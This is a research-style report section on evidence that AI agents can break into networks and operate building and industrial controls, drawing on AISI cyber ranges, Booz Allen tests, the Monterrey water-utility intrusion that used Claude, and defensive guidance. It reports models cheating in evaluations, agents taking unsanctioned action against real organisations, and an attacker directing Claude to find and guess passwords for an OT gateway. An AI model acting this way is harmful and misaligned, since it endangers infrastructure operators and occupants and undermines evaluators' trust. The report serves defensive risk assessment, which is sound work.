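AI agents have taken over simulated office networks, completed a simulated attack on industrial controls and moved real equipment in a laboratory. These results, almost all from 2026, support the fifth premise, that AI agents can find and operate building systems with less expertise and time than people need. The support is indirect because none of the tests is known to have used BACnet or LonWorks.

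### How evaluators score a range test

Designers of a cyber range divide the route to the goal into steps, and evaluators count how many the agent completes. The Last Ones, the office network range run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 computers in four connected subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range's 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones and scores agents by the milestones they reach.

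Evaluators usually report the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs and finished three of them. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, a little over halfway.

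A range with more steps is not necessarily harder. If every step has the same chance p of success and a single failure ends the run, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. To finish 30 percent of its runs, an agent would need p ≈ 0.96 on a 32-step range but only p ≈ 0.84 on a seven-step one. Real agents can retry steps, and steps differ in difficulty, so these figures do not measure any model's skill. But if a model finishes both ranges equally often, the steps of the shorter one are probably harder on average.

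Ten runs is also a small sample. If an agent finishes three of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent.

The computing budget, which evaluators measure in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), limits how long an agent can keep trying. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

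An attacker could afford many attempts at these prices. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 30 percent chance per attempt, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation fits a test range better than a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the staff or break something the intruder needed.

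The agent's starting position matters as much as its budget. Agents in AISI's ranges start with network access, and the two older ranges also have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A completed run can also overstate an agent's skill if the agent found a shortcut. AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of the task, and reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures cover AISI's cyber tasks in general, so they do not show how many range completions were genuine. A shortcut is less of a drawback in a real attack, because the attacker is not limited to the scope of a task.

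### The AI Security Institute's results

In AISI's April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step industrial range. Many large buildings have cooling towers, but this range imitates the kind of control technology used in power plants and factories, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT section and never reached the controls, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT).

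Weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so. The same version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three.

The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because it shows that a model can get through the IT part and then complete an attack on simulated controls.

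AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks, which it rates by how long they take a human expert. In February it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to measure its limit. The tasks cover general hacking skills, such as analysing compiled software, so they are weaker evidence about industrial controls than Cooling Tower is.

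Weaker versions of these abilities soon become available to everyone. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can often remove these models' safeguards, and developers cannot withdraw the models once they are released. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot released the model's weights soon afterwards.

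The latest known score on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, is three in ten, as none of the titles in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 announces a newer result. Several other models have since overtaken the one that achieved this score.

The institute's newest result comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range it described on 1 December. The range simulates the better-protected office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has several layers of protection, including automated defensive software, and its designers did not build in a route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

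The agents received an objective and no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents formed hypotheses about the systems and designed experiments to test them, behaviour that AISI said none of its earlier ranges had produced.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real networks. It had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than the designers intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get them to do the same things.

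The range represents an office network, so it gives no direct evidence about controls. But the April attempt on Cooling Tower failed in the IT part, and Zero Energy suggests that newer models are much better at IT. An office network is therefore probably less of an obstacle to an intruder trying to reach a building's controllers than it was in April, at least if nobody is monitoring it.

### Booz Allen's model rankings

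The American consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 models in September, nine American and nine Chinese (Booz Allen, 2026). The ranking averages a model's score for finding flaws in compiled software with its score for how far it gets through an intrusion into a Windows network without human help. The firm checks results against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the models' own reports.

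Mythos led Booz Allen's AI threat ranking with 80 points, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Given a stolen employee login, Mythos gained full administrative control of the network on every attempt, and three other models also gained full control. Without a login, only Mythos succeeded.

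The Next Web describes the network as defended, but Booz Allen's explanation mentions intrusion sensors as a way to verify results and does not describe anyone responding to the attacks. The test is therefore good evidence that models can take over an office network, but weaker evidence that they can do so while a security team tries to stop them.

Booz Allen deliberately tested each model without the supporting software that normally connects it to tools, keeps it on task and helps it recover from mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in that test, with 13 points, but rivalled Mythos when the firm added such software. The firm concluded that the risk depends on the whole system, not only on the model.

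Given this finding, a low score in the other tests may reflect the simple software the model was given, and an attacker with better software could get more from the same model. AISI, for example, used a simple agent set-up for its short tasks and acknowledges that better supporting software could improve results. For the same reason, a model's release date is a less reliable guide to when attackers will be able to use it well.

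By 28 October Booz Allen had extended the ranking to 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 had taken first place. It gained full control on every attempt, with and without a login. The best Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. The top-scoring Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor it. Several American models refused to carry out attacks without special authorisation from their provider, but still helped look for flaws.

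#### The zero scores on an unseen flaw

In the September tests, almost every model could find a flaw that the testers had planted. But all nine of the frontier models that the firm tested scored zero when the task was to find a real flaw that nobody had shown them in a large piece of widely used software. One model analysed the right component but judged it safe.

Booz Allen's account of this result is inconsistent. The Next Web points out that, in the same paragraph of the report, Booz Allen credits Anthropic's frontier models with spotting the flaw and Mythos with understanding it well enough to exploit it. The site suggests that the zero applies to the formal scoring, not to every attempt.

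Newer work has superseded the zero result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and showed that an attacker could exploit it. The September ranking did not include GPT-6 Astra.

Even if AI agents had been bad at finding new flaws, that would have protected buildings less than it protects modern software, because an intruder can often operate BACnet and Modbus controllers with ordinary commands.

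#### The test on physical equipment

In October the firm tested models against physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved the equipment.

The best-known figure from this test is "just over 16 minutes", but news reports disagree about what it measures. According to Townsend, it is the time the models took to reach the industrial control network after a compromise at the edge of the wider network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes manipulating equipment in the same 16 minutes. Townsend's version is safer to quote because it claims less. In that version, a defender would have some additional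 time after the intruder reached the control network and before it manipulated any equipment.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can operate real equipment, not only simulated controls. But Townsend and Daws name neither the protocols nor the equipment in their summaries. Operating a motor that accepts commands from anyone is a very different test from operating a controller that requires a password. The perfect score also makes it hard to tell how difficult the scenarios were.

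Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. It published the September ranking together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product that it says disrupts attacks by AI agents, and alarming results help sell such a product. AISI, which sells no products, has also found rapid progress, but it has published no test on physical equipment that could confirm the October result.

### Tests of planning and advice

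In some tests, a model plans an attack without carrying it out. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them how to achieve a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

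Surprisingly, three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded less often (17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts) than the best foreign open-weight model (36.2 percent). The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lower-scoring ones lacked the skill or refused some of the requests.

A sound plan may still fail on a real network because the target's records are out of date or a controller behaves unexpectedly, so the 90 percent figure is not a success rate for attacks. But it is relevant to how much expertise an attacker needs, since relating a goal to a particular industrial system used to require a specialist.

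*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes another report, from September, which found that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities use. Many building systems also contain PLCs, but advising a hacker is weaker evidence for the fifth premise than an agent carrying out an attack.

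### The 2025 Dragos competition

An earlier comparison between AI and people comes from a capture-the-flag contest run by Dragos. Players in such a contest prove they have solved each puzzle by finding a piece of text hidden in it, called the flag. Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year* describes the contest as focused on industrial control systems.

More than 1,000 teams entered the 2025 contest, which ran for 48 hours at the end of October. One entrant was CAI, an AI agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth. It solved 32 of the 34 puzzles, and the three best human teams each solved 33.

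CAI's makers fetched the puzzles, submitted the answers and gave it minor guidance, and it used every hint the organisers offered. Its makers stopped it after 24 hours, so its final rank may understate how well it could have done.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work for the company that makes CAI, say it reached 10,000 points 37 percent faster than the average of the top five teams. One slow starter lowers that average considerably. The fastest of the five scored 1,789 points an hour up to that mark, only 3 percent behind CAI's 1,846. The agent was therefore about as fast as the best human team over the first five and a half hours, which was already notable in 2025.

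The contest mostly tested skills for investigating attacks. Players examined malware, computer logs and recordings of network traffic. Some recordings contained Modbus or DNP3, a protocol common among electricity and water companies. An agent that can interpret a recorded Modbus command has some useful knowledge of the protocol, but it has not shown that it could run a pump.

### Which protocols and equipment the tests used

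Only the Dragos competition is known to have included one of the building protocols compared earlier.

| Test | What the agent worked on | Protocols and equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Simulated office network | Office IT | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial controls | Not named in AISI's posts | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs |
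| Zero Energy | Simulated office network with automated defences | Office IT | GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run |
| Booz Allen ranking | Windows network | Office IT | Claude Opus 5 gained full control on every attempt |
| Booz Allen equipment test | Isolated OT laboratory | Physical equipment of an unnamed kind | Models met every objective in 8 scenarios |
| Frenos study | Information about industrial targets | No running equipment | 3 of 10 models succeeded about 90% of the time |
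| Dragos competition | Puzzles | Recorded Modbus and DNP3 traffic | CAI solved 32 of 34 |

BACnet and LonWorks do not appear in the accounts of any of these tests. Either could have been present in the Booz Allen laboratory, and someone may have tested an agent against them elsewhere. But the best-known results are not direct evidence about the protocols that run most building controls.

The nearest thing to a test on building equipment is an assessment of a manufacturer's heat pumps, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe briefly. They say that CAI gained the ability to change heating settings remotely, but they call the work free of human intervention in one place and semi-autonomous in another, so it is unclear how much help the agent had. The weaknesses were basic, including poorly protected passwords, and the manufacturer had not fixed them more than 120 days after the first warning.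 The case is evidence that an agent can find and operate heating equipment that its maker has left exposed, but it does not show what an agent can do with an old protocol.

### What carries over to buildings

The lack of defenders in AISI's two older ranges makes them less realistic as tests of attacks on large companies than on buildings. A bank may have a team that watches its network day and night, so results from an undefended range would overstate an agent's chances there. Many building networks have nobody in that role, and some owners do not know that their controllers are online. An undefended range may therefore resemble a typical building network fairly well.

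The tests are less realistic about how an attacker gets in, because AISI gives its agents access to the network, while a real intruder has to gain it. How much the need to gain access protects a building depends on the building's network connections. It offers little protection to the 40,200 Niagara systems that Censys found exposed in March 2026, although some of them would still require a password. The ranges don't test whether an agent could reach a controller on a properly separated network.

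Once an AI agent reaches the controls, buildings that use the older protocols may be easier to attack than the industrial sites that the tests are meant to represent, but no test has measured this. The industrial tests may have included better-protected equipment, though this is unclear from the published accounts.

An agent that can operate equipment may not be able to cause harm with it. Models moved machines in the October test, but the published results do not show how well agents can keep control of a building's equipment or get past its independent limit devices. But some harmful changes require little understanding of the equipment. In the French supermarkets, attackers spoiled food by starting a function that the refrigerators already had.

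The claim about expertise has better support than the claim about time. In Zero Energy, the agents worked from an objective alone, so the person who set it would not have had to direct the attack. That person would still have needed access to a capable model without its safeguards. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might do better with an agent than either would alone.

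The evidence on how long AI agents take is mixed. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but it gives no comparable time for the models. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for Zero Energy, which is long enough for an alert owner to notice the attack. But the attacker does not have to be present while the agent runs, and can run several agents at once. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI could quietly map an industrial network and look for weaknesses without the time limits that human hackers face.

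Sabin notes that even a failed attack might disrupt industrial systems, because they can be sensitive to unexpected traffic. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in building controllers when unusual messages made some of their 20 devices stop responding. A range that scores a run by its completed steps would record such an attempt as a failure, even though a building's occupants could lose their ventilation.

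A direct test would put current agents on an isolated installation with real BACnet and LonWorks controllers, an ordinary gateway and working limit devices. It would record changes in temperature and airflow as well as how many controllers the agents reached. The Swiss test installation that hosted a hackathon on building automation shows that such a laboratory is practical. An occupied building would be a poor substitute because a mistake would affect the people inside. The installation would also need to be isolated carefully, because in an earlier cyber evaluation AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

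## How AI has been used in real operations and what it changes

Attackers have used AI in real intrusions since at least 2025. Two cases from 2026 involved operational technology (OT). One was a break-in at a Mexican water utility, and the other was a campaign against Siemens controllers that led five American agencies to issue a warning. No AI agent is known to have disrupted equipment in either case. Both cases are good evidence that AI saves attackers time, but weaker evidence that it replaces expertise. Security specialists disagree about how much either effect matters.

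### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The utility provides water and drainage in the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help examine the part about the utility.

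Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyzes more than 350 files, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker relied on commercial models, using Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and produce reports in Spanish.

In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Without being asked to look for control systems, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which linked the utility's control systems to its office computers. Claude identified the gateway's purpose, classified it as an important target, and found that a single password protected its web page. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

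The gateway was therefore reachable from the office network, but the attacker could not control anything through it because it had an ordinary password that was neither the manufacturer's default nor easy to guess. Many of the exposed LonTalk gateways that Claroty examined, however, had no protection or still used a default key.

It is hard to say how much the attacker needed Claude to find the gateway. A human intruder who saw the name of an unfamiliar industrial product could have looked it up in a few minutes. Dragos says that mapping such a network by hand usually takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed, but it gives no measured comparison. A stronger reason to think AI mattered is that the attacker seems to have had no interest in control systems until Claude pointed one out. This is inferred from recovered files, which are weaker evidence of what an attacker knew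 than of what they did.

There is clearer evidence that AI sped up the attacker's work. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line script, and kept improving it as parts failed. A separate program for directing the compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. The techniques were already public, but Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours.

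Dragos's investigators had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. They thought that current models offered no new abilities specific to OT, and that AI mainly makes OT more visible to attackers who are already in an office network. Dragos also claims that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells monitoring for industrial networks. Its caution about autonomous attacks is more persuasive, since a more alarming account would have helped its sales.

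Dragos's judgement of what models can do is now more out of date than its judgement of what attackers do. By October, models had moved physical equipment in the laboratory tests that Townsend described, but no published case shows an attacker using a model to do this in a real facility.

### The American warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which warned of an active threat to a family of Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

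According to the agencies, attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses in the controllers, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. To find targets, they used the same kind of internet scanning services that researchers use to count exposed devices. The controllers most at risk had outdated software or improperly configured passwords.

The agencies believed the attackers were studying particular sites and refining their tools so they could cause disruption later. The attackers read data stored in controllers and in some cases wrote to it, possibly as a test. The agencies described no resulting damage. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this reconnaissance and testing from confirmed destructive attacks.

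The agencies did not report any autonomous agents either. People used AI to write scripts and then used the scripts themselves. The warning is evidence that AI makes one part of an attack easier, not that an agent can carry out the whole attack.

Commercial Facilities was one of the six sectors the attackers targeted most. The US government includes hotels, shops, offices and stadiums in this sector, so the warning is directly relevant to large buildings. But the agencies did not say what the targeted controllers did. A PLC might run a hotel's chillers or an amusement park ride. The scripts also used a Siemens protocol, so the campaign adds no direct evidence about BACnet or LonWorks.

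The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools. They gave no measurements and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. The attackers also built on free software that already let a computer communicate with these controllers. That software had already reduced some of the expertise and time required, and the warning does not separate its effect from that of AI.

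### How much of the work attackers give to AI

The most automated campaign on record targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure, but did not focus on control systems. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and linked the attackers, who used its Claude Code agent, to the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

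A simple calculation shows what such a share could mean for the number of attacks. If AI does a fraction f of the work and people's time is the only limit, the same people can run

1 / (1 − f)

times as many operations. For f = 0.8 the answer is five, and for f = 0.9 it is ten. The real gain could be smaller, because a percentage of the work is not necessarily a percentage of the time. The remaining tasks may be the slowest ones, such as choosing targets and checking the agent's results.

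AI agents being tested in 2026 also entered real outside systems, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Sinkewicz's *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (2026). Anthropic reported no building controls among the systems its models had entered.

### Knowledge of unfamiliar equipment

Those who expect AI to change a great deal argue that buildings and factories used to be protected by a shortage of people who understood their equipment. Interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Harry Thomas of Frenos said that operators can no longer hide behind "security through obscurity". Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consulting firm Accenture, said that current models could guide somebody with no knowledge of OT into doing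 very dangerous things. Both men work for companies that sell security services, but the five American agencies, which have no such commercial interest, made a similar claim about expertise.

In September, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another model from the same manufacturer. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in Claude fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. But the researchers needed considerable expertise to get past dead ends and false leads, and they told Cybersecurity Dive that significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat such an attack without human guidance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can help specialists than that it can replace them.

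Forescout also questions the assumption that attackers will usually prefer a controller's normal commands to a complicated software flaw. AI makes flaws easier to exploit, and exploiting one can sometimes give an attacker more control than the normal commands do. This matters more for newer equipment that checks who is sending commands than for a building controller that accepts a new set point from anyone, because a flaw in the newer equipment's software may offer a way around the check.

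An undated article in IIoT World, a publication about industrial technology, takes the opposing view that AI speeds up existing methods but "does not lower the expertise barrier". One reason it gives is that AI has difficulty with industrial protocols such as DNP3. That now looks weak, because the AI agent CAI solved nearly all the puzzles in the 2025 Dragos competition, which included recordings of DNP3 traffic. The article's stronger reason is that software for disrupting a physical process has to suit the equipment at a particular site, and its makers need somewhere to test it.

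How much AI helps probably depends on the protocol. BACnet's readable names and units may be enough for an inexperienced intruder to recognise a room temperature, but a Modbus register means little without the manufacturer's documentation. Claude looked up such documentation easily in Monterrey. Most security specialists know LonWorks less well than the other two, so a model trained on its manuals could make a large difference. No published test has measured how much AI's help varies between these protocols.

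### Whether small targets become worth attacking

AI may also make it worthwhile to attack buildings that never justified a skilled attacker's time. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that there might be only 12 examples of some industrial systems in the world. Learning to attack such a system used to make little sense because the attacker could not reuse the work elsewhere. Wieczorek said this no longer matters when the cost is "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (large language model).

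The argument is about costs and returns. If an attack succeeds with probability p, is worth V to the attacker when it succeeds, and costs C, a criminal who wants money should attempt it only if

pV > C.

In an invented example, a criminal has a 2 percent chance of obtaining $5,000 from the owner of a small office building by interfering with its heating. The expected return is $100. A specialist who must spend 20 hours on the attack, and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, would lose $900 on average. If the attack cost $3, which is Wieczorek's figure, it would make an average profit of $97.

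But the $3 figure comes from a remark in an interview, and Forescout measured a cost of $536, almost 180 times as much. At that cost the same attack would lose money, even without counting the researchers' time. The two figures describe different tasks. Understanding a piece of equipment may cost little, while making an attack work on it can still be expensive. An attacker could also reuse the work. If the same controller were in 100 buildings, the $536 would come to about $5 per building.

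The formula also implies that no attack is worthwhile if V is zero, however cheap AI makes it. Cheaper attacks matter most for extortion, where small sums can add up, and for sabotage, where the value to the attacker is not money.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the number of targets to grow for another reason. Human attackers can manage only a few intrusions at a time, so even well-funded groups have to be selective. Agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and adapt to each, whereas conventional malware repeats the same steps everywhere, so a single software update can stop it everywhere.

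That difference could matter for buildings because installations vary. Two buildings may store a pump's target speed in different registers, so a fixed script that works in one may fail in the other. An agent could check the documentation and adjust. So far this is a forecast. The attacks on refrigeration in October and November 2026 reached hundreds of shops, but they reportedly targeted one manufacturer's controllers, so a single method could have been enough.

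Some evidence suggests that attackers are using AI agents on specialised products. In November Amazon said that hackers linked to China had used AI agents to exploit a previously unknown flaw in medical software, according to a news summary in Girder's *Industrial Cyber Brief*. The summary does not name the software, so it is unclear how obscure the product was.

### Whether exposed devices were already easy to misuse

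The main objection to these arguments is that many control systems never required much skill to attack. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for the security company Finite State, told Alspach that much of what he had seen in OT did not "require anything particularly novel". He thought AI increases the volume and pace of ordinary attacks. He only partly agrees with this objection, because he also thought AI could bring more utilities within attackers' reach.

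Earlier events support McConnell's view of the skill involved. Anyone with a web browser could have operated some of the water-facility screens that Censys found, and the attacks in Lappeenranta and Lviv predated capable AI agents. The attackers in the Siemens campaign used AI, but they looked for outdated software and weak passwords, which people had exploited for years.

There are few known attacks on building systems. If a lack of skill had been the only thing protecting exposed systems, attackers who already had the skill should have caused more incidents. Unless most incidents go unreported, those attackers probably lacked a motive.

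AI's technical skill probably changes little for internet-connected systems that are already easy to control, though its speed could still matter. The skill makes more difference when an attacker first has to get through an office network. The attacker may also overlook the building controls there, and Dragos's evidence from Monterrey is directly relevant to that possibility. An AI agent that examines every server on a network will probably pay attention to a gateway that a thief looking for customer records would ignore.

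### Whether lasting damage still needs knowledge of the site

Another reason for doubt is that an attacker with access to a control system may still be unable to cause a particular physical effect. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, wrote in an undated comment on tensions in the Middle East that disruptive industrial attacks need extensive planning and a "deep understanding of the targeted industrial process", and have historically taken a long time to develop. The institute was describing industrial attacks in general and did not say whether AI would shorten that work.

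In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, an expert, Thielemann, says AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so hacktivists or anyone else determined enough can learn how a control loop works. This is true of general knowledge, but drawings and manuals may not record what technicians have changed since the equipment was installed, such as a replaced limit switch or a fan that now runs by hand.

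The need for site-specific knowledge probably protects buildings less than it protects the industrial plants that SANS had in mind. A chemical process may have been designed for one factory, whereas air-handling units in different offices work on the same principles. Some exposed devices also reveal the names operators use for rooms and equipment, which can help an intruder. To cut off the heating, an attacker may need to know little more than which value is the set point.

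More precise effects are harder to achieve. An attacker would have to understand a boiler's separate limit devices to damage it, or know which readings the staff watch to mislead them. The French blood service saved its stock because its alarms detected the change. An intruder who knew the site better might have tried to interfere with those alarms first.

However, an attack can last a long time without being precise, as the locked devices in the German office building showed. The harm depends on how long staff can run a building by hand. In a SANS survey, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited the survey in a November 2026 report on AI and industrial security.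 The figure covers organisations that run industrial equipment and may not apply to offices, where people can often go home. But it suggests that an attacker may need less knowledge of a site to disrupt it for several days than to break a particular machine.

### Reach, ability and speed

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that AI could let attackers reach more systems, that it could let more people attack them, and that it could make each attack faster.

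Suppose a city has 1,000 large buildings. Forty have controls that accept commands from anyone on the internet. Another 200 have controls that can be reached only from the office network. Two attackers have the necessary skills, and each has time for five buildings a year. They can't get through the office networks. Assume that every attack on an open building succeeds and that nobody attacks the same building twice.

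| Situation | Attacks there is time for | Buildings open to attack | Buildings attacked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers without AI | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Ten times as many attackers | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| The same two attackers, ten times as fast | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Both changes together | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Both changes, and AI gets through half the office networks | 1,000 | 140 | 140 |

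More attackers and faster attacks have the same effect here, and neither can push the total above 40, the number of open buildings. This limit is the strongest part of the sceptics' case, because skill cannot create a network path where none exists. If the owners of 30 exposed buildings made them unreachable from both the internet and the office network, the limit in the first four rows would fall to ten, and all the attackers' extra capacity would go unused.

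The last row shows that the sceptics' argument is incomplete, because what an attacker can reach depends on where the attacker already is, and getting there can take skill. AI does not increase the number of exposed systems, but if it makes office networks easier to enter, attackers can reach more building systems from inside them. The tests described earlier suggest that agents have become good at entering networks that nobody is watching. In Monterrey, AI did much of the work that took the attacker as far as the gateway's login page, but Dragos does not say how much of the initial break-in depended on AI.

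The claim that more people can now carry out attacks has less support from real cases than from tests. The Monterrey attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and still found a gateway, but could not get past its password. The attackers behind the Siemens campaign may have been experts who used AI for convenience. No public case yet shows a novice using AI to operate a building's equipment or any other control system. Such a case could be hard to recognise because investigators often cannot identify an attacker, let alone judge how skilled they were before using AI.

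The claim that AI speeds up attacks has the best support. Dragos measured the effect indirectly in the attacker's files, the American agencies reported it in a separate campaign, and even IIoT World, in its sceptical article, accepts that AI accelerates existing methods. In a talk meant to separate real developments from hype, Dragos chief executive Robert M. Lee also presents acceleration as the main change.

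A faster attack gives a building owner less time between a break-in to the office network and the first attempt to enter the building controls. According to Dragos, Claude found the Monterrey gateway within hours. Staff who check security alerts once a week would probably miss an attack that fast, though they might catch a slower one. If nobody checks the alerts, the speed makes little difference to that building, but it leaves the attacker more time for the next one.

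## Removing internet exposure, separating networks and controlling remote access

Building owners can remove the network paths that an attacker's AI needs, even though they cannot slow the AI down. Doing so addresses the second and third premises, that gateways have joined building systems to other networks and that outsiders can reach many of them. The methods predate AI agents and still apply. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI-driven software to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA says this software makes attacks faster and more numerous without changing attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. Its first advice is to limit the number of systems that face the internet.

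### Listing every device and connection

The work starts with an inventory, because an owner cannot disconnect a device that nobody knows about. A useful inventory records what each device controls, which protocol and software version it uses, who maintains it and what it connects to.

Contractors' equipment is the easiest to miss. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners whose contractors have remote access may not realise that their controllers are exposed. Scanning the owner's internet addresses would not find a chiller contractor's cellular gateway, because its address belongs to the mobile network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, suggests arranging for outside firms to share the addresses of the equipment they connect. It also tells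 buyers to find out about every component in a product, since an undocumented one may add a connection. Somebody still has to open the control cabinets and check the equipment inside against the contracts.

Scanning from inside the building needs care. WBDG cautions that the scanning tools IT departments normally use can make building controls fail. Software that only listens to network traffic is less likely to cause failures, but it misses devices that send nothing while it is listening.

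In *Your security program knows about the firewall*, Pogorelec (2026) reports survey data showing that few OT security programmes closely monitor building systems, and that organisations with a poor view of their OT equipment tend to have longer outages after an incident. A good inventory could shorten an outage by helping staff identify what to check. But budgets could also explain the pattern, because organisations with more money may have both better inventories and more people to make repairs.

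### Taking controllers and gateways off the public internet

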